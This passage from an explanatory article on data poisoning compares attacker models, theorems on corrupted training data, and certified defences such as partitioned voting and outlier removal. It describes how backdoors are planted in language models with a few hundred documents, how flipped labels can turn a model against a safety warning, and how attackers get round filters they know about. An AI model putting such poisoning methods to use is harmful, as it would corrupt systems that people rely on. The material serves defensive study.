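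For one broad group of efficient learners, the gap is at most a factor of two. These learners ignore contradictory examples, so adding the same comment once as abusive and once as acceptable doesn't affect the result. The malicious adversary therefore needs two forged examples to imitate one replacement by the nasty adversary, one to cancel the genuine example and one to take its place. This means one can turn a learner of this kind that tolerates 10 percent malicious noise into a learner that tolerates almost 5 percent nasty noise. The class of rules with the much larger gap is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class has such a gap.

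### Which mistakes are harmless

Underestimating what the attacker sees does little harm if the learner relies on averages and has plenty of data. Mistaking nasty noise for malicious noise can roughly double the error, as long as the learner works for every distribution. Treating deliberately chosen corruption as random is much worse, because the error may stay high however much data the developer collects. A developer who uses one corruption rate for the whole dataset can also badly underestimate corruption that falls on a small part of it.

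In the earlier example of annotators who sabotage a topic, 250 of 10,000 preference pairs concerned a painkiller, and 126 false labels were enough to turn the model against the warning. A saboteur who sees all the labels can flip exactly 126. An oblivious saboteur could decide in advance to flip each painkiller label with a probability of 60 percent, which takes about 150 flips and produces a false majority 99.9 percent of the time. Seeing the labels saves only about 24 flips, or a quarter of a percent of the dataset. With a hundred times as many pairs, the oblivious saboteur would need a probability of only 51 percent, so seeing the labels would give almost no advantage.

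Treating this saboteur as random noise is a far bigger mistake, because only about four of 150 random flips would affect the painkiller.

For an intruder at a data vendor, the choice between malicious and nasty noise depends on how the vendor's inputs were selected. Suppose the vendor supplies 5 percent of a developer's data, and the intruder rewrites all of it. If the developer gave each vendor a random selection of inputs, the intruder controls a random selection of the examples. Malicious noise is then an accurate enough model for the whole dataset, even though the intruder can do anything within the vendor's part. If the vendor specialises in one field, the intruder's examples are not a random selection, and the developer should assume nasty noise.

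Confusing the two models changes the lowest guaranteed average error by less than a factor of two. Assuming that contractors make independent random mistakes matters far more, because the developer would then expect more data to bring the error close to zero. As in the earlier tax law example, the developer has no protection under either model in a field where only this vendor supplies data.

### How far the theorems reach for large neural networks

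The theorems on nasty and malicious noise concern only average error, so they don't rule out the attacks that Hanneke and colleagues cite, which raise the error on a chosen input from, say, 1 percent to 50 percent. Blanc and Valiant's theorem is broader because it covers any yes-or-no test of the finished model that is fixed in advance, such as whether the model responds to a certain trigger. With enough extra data and a random subsample, seeing the dataset would give a backdoor attacker almost no additional power. But the theorem only compares an attacker who sees the dataset with one who doesn't, and both might succeed.

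It also measures corruption as a rate, which a random subsample leaves roughly unchanged. When the number of planted documents is fixed, subsampling also reduces how many the model trains on. If a developer trains on a random tenth of a corpus that contains 250 planted documents, only about 25 remain, too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. But the developer also loses nine tenths of the clean data, and the publisher can plant more documents to compensate, just as it can with a filter.

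The results on statistical queries apply to neural networks when the training batches are large enough. At each step, training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, which is like asking one statistical query for each weight. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, compare the batch size b with the rounding error ρ in the gradient, for gradient values between −1 and 1. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, training can't learn anything that a statistical-query algorithm couldn't. If b is below 1/(8ρ), someone can design a network whose training imitates any learning algorithm, including ones as fragile as the toy example.

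With 8 bits of precision, 1/(8ρ) is 32 examples and 1/ρ² is about 65,000. With 24 bits, the figures are about 2 million and 280 trillion. So at high precision, even very large batches don't guarantee that training behaves like a statistical-query algorithm. Training an ordinary network may still behave like one, since ordinary networks aren't designed to imitate other algorithms, as Abbe and colleagues' networks were.

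Even if it does, the theorem on adaptive adversaries requires an unrealistic amount of data. For a model with 13 billion weights, each training step counts as 13 billion questions. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 600 trillion examples for a single step, ignoring constants. Souly and colleagues trained a model of that size on 260 billion tokens in total. The formula allows for the worst possible series of questions, so real training may need far less data, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

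The equivalence between nasty and malicious noise is even harder to apply, because it requires a learner that works on every distribution of inputs. A language model only has to work on the kinds of text that people actually write, which is closer to the setting where the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large. But the proof of that gap relies on a secret key hidden in the labels, and it is unclear whether anything in ordinary text plays a similar role. A developer therefore can't tell from these theorems how much more dangerous it is for an attacker to delete training text than to add it.

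## How strong an attacker a defence should assume

Developers can learn little from the theorems about networks as large as language models, so they have to decide for themselves which attackers to prepare for. Some researchers hold that only a guarantee against the worst possible attacker is worth having, because attackers can read about any other defence and work out how to evade it. Others argue that published attacks assume access that real attackers lack, and that preparing for them needlessly reduces accuracy and wastes money.

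### Defences that fail once attackers know them

The best-known evidence for assuming a strong attacker concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of the nine defences it studied from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks used the model's gradient to find small changes to an input that would alter the answer. Some defences stopped those attacks by making the gradient useless, and they seemed robust until they were tested with attacks designed to work around this.

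Defences against poisoning can fail in the same way. Suppose the forum trains only on comments from accounts that are more than a week old. In a test with new spam accounts, this rule removes every planted comment. But if an attacker who knows the rule opens the accounts eight days early, the rule removes none of them.

A proof avoids this problem because it covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and a guarantee against 250 planted comments may offer no protection against 1,000.

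### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research no longer reflects how people attack machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The researchers then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector sent human analysts 9,174 pages that it could not classify confidently. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. These pages used crude tricks, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16).

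The researchers couldn't tell from a page how its author had made it, so they couldn't rule out that someone had used a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in the slides for a 2023 talk, in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The sample also leaves out the attacks that worked best. The analysts saw only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so a malicious page that it confidently classified as harmless would never have reached them.

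An evasion contest from 2021 suggests that researchers also measure attackers' effort badly. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors, and four teams managed it for every page. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries an attack sends to the model. The winners sent 320 and the third-place team 608, so by this measure the winners' attack took much less effort. But the winners were two people who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-place team was one person who finished on day 12.

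Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent included experiments on real systems, and 27 percent didn't mention economics.

Some later researchers agree with them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats don't justify the resources a robust model requires, because an attack is unlikely or something other than machine learning can stop it more effectively, though they also describe cases where a robust model is necessary. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems use a lot of resources and achieve little.

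Most of this evidence concerns attacks on finished models, so it applies only partly to poisoning. A phisher can keep trying until a page gets through, so crude guesses are often enough. A poisoner may wait months for the next model and never learn whether the attack worked, which probably deters criminals who want quick money. But a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of absence for poisoning than for phishing.

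### Whether poisoners have the access that papers assume

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues make a similar criticism of poisoning research in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). Earlier researchers had tested their attacks under different conditions, even when the attacks had the same goal. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success depended heavily on details of the test, and they warn that existing attacks may not work in realistic settings. They built standard benchmarks for comparing attacks fairly. Their study predates today's language models, but the warning still applies to any success rate from a single experimental setup.

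*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners. All the kinds of attack that researchers study were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they really do.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) critically evaluates poisoning attacks on federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without sending in their data. The assumed corruption rate matters so much there because of the number of devices. To corrupt a tenth of the phones, an attacker needs ten in an experiment that simulates 100, but ten million in a service with 100 million.

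In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) raise two objections for language models, though they did no experiments of their own. First, they argue that papers seldom justify the assumption that an attacker can reach the data. Developers often keep their data private, clean it thoroughly and supervise annotators. Second, they argue that attackers lose control once training begins. For example, preference training may undo what someone planted in the earlier examples that taught the model to follow instructions.

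The first objection is now weaker, at least for some kinds of data. Carlini and colleagues bought domains that would have let them replace images in public datasets, and a contractor has admitted to choosing the worst answers on purpose. The paper by He and colleagues itself mentions web crawls and dishonest annotators as realistic routes. The evidence on the second objection is mixed. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences for a company, but the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned often ran the attacker's command even after clean training. A developer therefore can't count on later training to remove whatever an attacker planted.

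*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers make another generous assumption, that the attacker knows how the developer will train the model and can therefore rehearse the attack. But researchers can also underestimate attackers. The same review found that almost nobody had studied poisoning by deletion, which someone with write access to a vendor's files might be able to carry out.

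### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. For the forum, their method would work as follows:

1. Split the 100,000 comments into 1,000 groups of about 100. A fixed formula assigns each comment to a group using only that comment and its label, so adding a comment doesn't move any others. (For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.)
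2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let all 1,000 models vote on each new comment.

A planted comment ends up in one group, so it can affect only one model. Suppose 750 models classify a new comment as abusive and 250 classify it as acceptable, a lead of 500 votes. At worst, each planted comment changes one model's vote and reduces the lead by two, so a tie takes at least 250 planted comments. To withstand 250 insertions, the forum needs a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models even if they all agree.

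The guarantee also covers deletions. Replacing a comment counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so a lead of 500 protects against only about 125 replacements. The guarantee applies to each input separately, including one that contains a trigger. Like Hanneke and colleagues' certificates, it shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which the vote stayed correct on at least half of the test images.

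| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A model can learn a lot about digits from only 50 images, and the vote corrects most of the remaining mistakes. Training all 1,200 models takes less than seven hours on one graphics processor. An ordinary network trained on all the digits gets over 99 percent right, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by about three percentage points.

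The defence reduces accuracy much more on photographs. Ordinary networks classify over 90 percent of them correctly, but a vote among 50 models is right only 70 percent of the time. Protection against 250 insertions would require at least 500 models, each trained on 100 photographs, and judging by the table, such models would probably be too inaccurate to produce the necessary lead.

A defence can give much more protection for the same loss of accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups, this version was right 89 percent of the time, and its answers for at least half of the photographs withstood 392 changed labels. A forum that collects its own comments and buys only the labels could therefore get this extra protection.

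### Why the method doesn't suit pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained their largest language model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. If a developer split that text among 500 models, each would get 520 million tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. To keep all the models at full size, the developer would need 130 trillion tokens and 500 times the computing power, both to train the models and to answer each question. Voting also works badly for writing. A sentence can usually continue in many good ways, so even models trained on clean data would often choose different ones, and the winner's lead would be small.

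A better algorithm would probably not solve the problem. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a stronger version of the vote, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit that would apply to every method. If a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, ignoring constants. The paper proves this in several cases but not in general.

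Suppose a useful language model needs at least 40 billion tokens. A corpus of 260 billion tokens is only 6.5 times that size, so if the conjecture applies to language models, the corpus could tolerate only a handful of poisoned documents in the worst case.

The worst-case assumption is far more pessimistic than the experimental results, however. Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that a single planted document can compromise a model, whereas 100 failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. A developer who trusted that result could split the training data among five models and let them vote. An attacker would have to compromise three of them, and 250 documents are too few to put even 100 in each of three shares. Each model would train on 52 billion tokens, enough for a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

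Five models are much more practical than 500, but the estimate of how well they protect comes from an experiment with one kind of planted text. An attacker who found a way to plant the backdoor with 50 documents per model would need only 150 in total.

### Removing outliers before training

In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed a kind of certificate that takes less computation. The learner first removes outliers, such as examples far from the average of their class, and then trains a single model on the rest. Planted examples survive only if they look fairly ordinary, which limits the harm each can do.

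The certificate measures that harm by the loss, which is how badly a rule fits the data. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted examples together. Because loss is never negative, the rule's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed that total. The highest total an attacker could force, using only examples that pass the filter, is therefore an upper limit on the loss on clean data. For simple rules that add up weighted features, a computer can estimate this limit.

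The argument assumes that genuine outliers have little effect on the model, so that removing them does little harm. This could be wrong for the forum's Welsh comments, which make up only 2 percent of the data and may look unusual for that reason. If the filter removes most of them, the learner will have few examples of abuse in Welsh. Planted comments can also shift the averages that the filter uses, unless the forum calculates those averages from data it trusts.

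Levine and Feizi point out that this certificate, unlike theirs, covers overall accuracy rather than any particular input. It assumes that the attacker adds examples and that the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data. A model could therefore satisfy it and still contain a backdoor. Both papers call their defences "certified", so a buyer who looks only for that word could get the wrong protection.

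### Separating access from knowledge

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Pessimists worry mostly about what an attacker knows, while their critics object mostly to how much access papers assume the attacker has. A developer can set these two assumptions separately, and they place very different demands on a defence.

Assuming that an attacker has more access than they really do makes a defence perform worse. On CIFAR-10, allowing for added and deleted images as well as changed labels greatly reduced both the model's accuracy and the number of changes it could withstand.

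A defence often loses little by overestimating what an attacker knows. The results on adaptive adversaries suggest that an attacker who sees the data gains little over one who doesn't, if the learner relies on averages and has enough data. Knowledge of a defence also spreads more easily than access to data, because anyone can read a paper but few people can log in to a vendor's systems. It therefore makes sense to assume that attackers know the defence but have only the access that their route into the training data allows.

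Apruzzese and colleagues recommend specifying what an attacker can read and write in every component of a system, including those that collect training data. The forum therefore needs different assumptions for its hired workers, members of the public and an intruder at a vendor.

The budget should reflect how much work an attacker would have to do. Suppose a developer wants to prepare for someone who controls 10,000 web pages. At the rate in Graf and colleagues' tests, about 720 would pass the filters. Other filters may be looser, so testing the model with several times that number of planted documents would be sensible. Choosing a budget involves the same trade-off as choosing K for Trim-K.

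Budgets should count sources as well as examples. Keeping each source's examples together adapts Levine and Feizi's vote to this. If the forum has 100 vendors, it can train 20 models, each on the data of five different vendors. A corrupt vendor then affects only one model, however many bad comments it supplies. If the models vote 16 to 4, five corrupt vendors can't change the result, because they can switch at most five votes, which would still leave a majority of 11 to 9.

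This adaptation works less well when vendors specialise. If one vendor supplies all the comments about tax law, only one model learns about the subject, and the other 19 will outvote it. The method works best when the forum gives each vendor a random selection of comments.

Tests should separate knowledge from access in the same way. The forum can give its testers a full description of the defence but only the access a real attacker would have. Testers who know about the rule on new accounts will open theirs eight days early, but they still can't edit other people's comments or change labels. A defence that passes this test could still fail against a cleverer attacker, so a proof is better where one is practical.

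The developer also has to state which harm the defence covers. "The average error stays below 4 percent" and "250 planted comments can't change the verdict on this comment" are both useful guarantees, but neither implies the other. Fendley and colleagues list several measures that would make tests easier to compare, including how often the attack succeeds, how well the model does on clean data, and whether the effect persists after further training.

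The last step is to compare the cost of a defence with the risk. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate how likely an attack is from what it would cost the attacker and what the attacker would gain, then combine this with the damage it would do. Suppose a defence costs the forum $50,000 a year, and the forum expects a 2 percent annual chance of an attack that does $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the defence isn't worth buying. A bank with the same chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $200,000 a year and should probably buy it.

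The probability is the weakest part of this calculation because few cases of poisoning are known. Some attackers also have motives other than money. The people behind Poison Fountain say they want to damage AI systems, so an estimate based only on financial gain would understate how likely they are to attack.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly does not specify how strong an attacker to assume. In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published an information sheet called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to record where their data come from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and control access. These steps would help against an intruder who alters a vendor's files after the vendor has signed them but, like the image fingerprints, they help much less against publishers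 who poison their own pages from the start.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including some that employers use to choose job applicants, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 15 requires protection to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't specify a corruption rate, a budget or what the attacker knows, so providers will have to choose and justify those assumptions.
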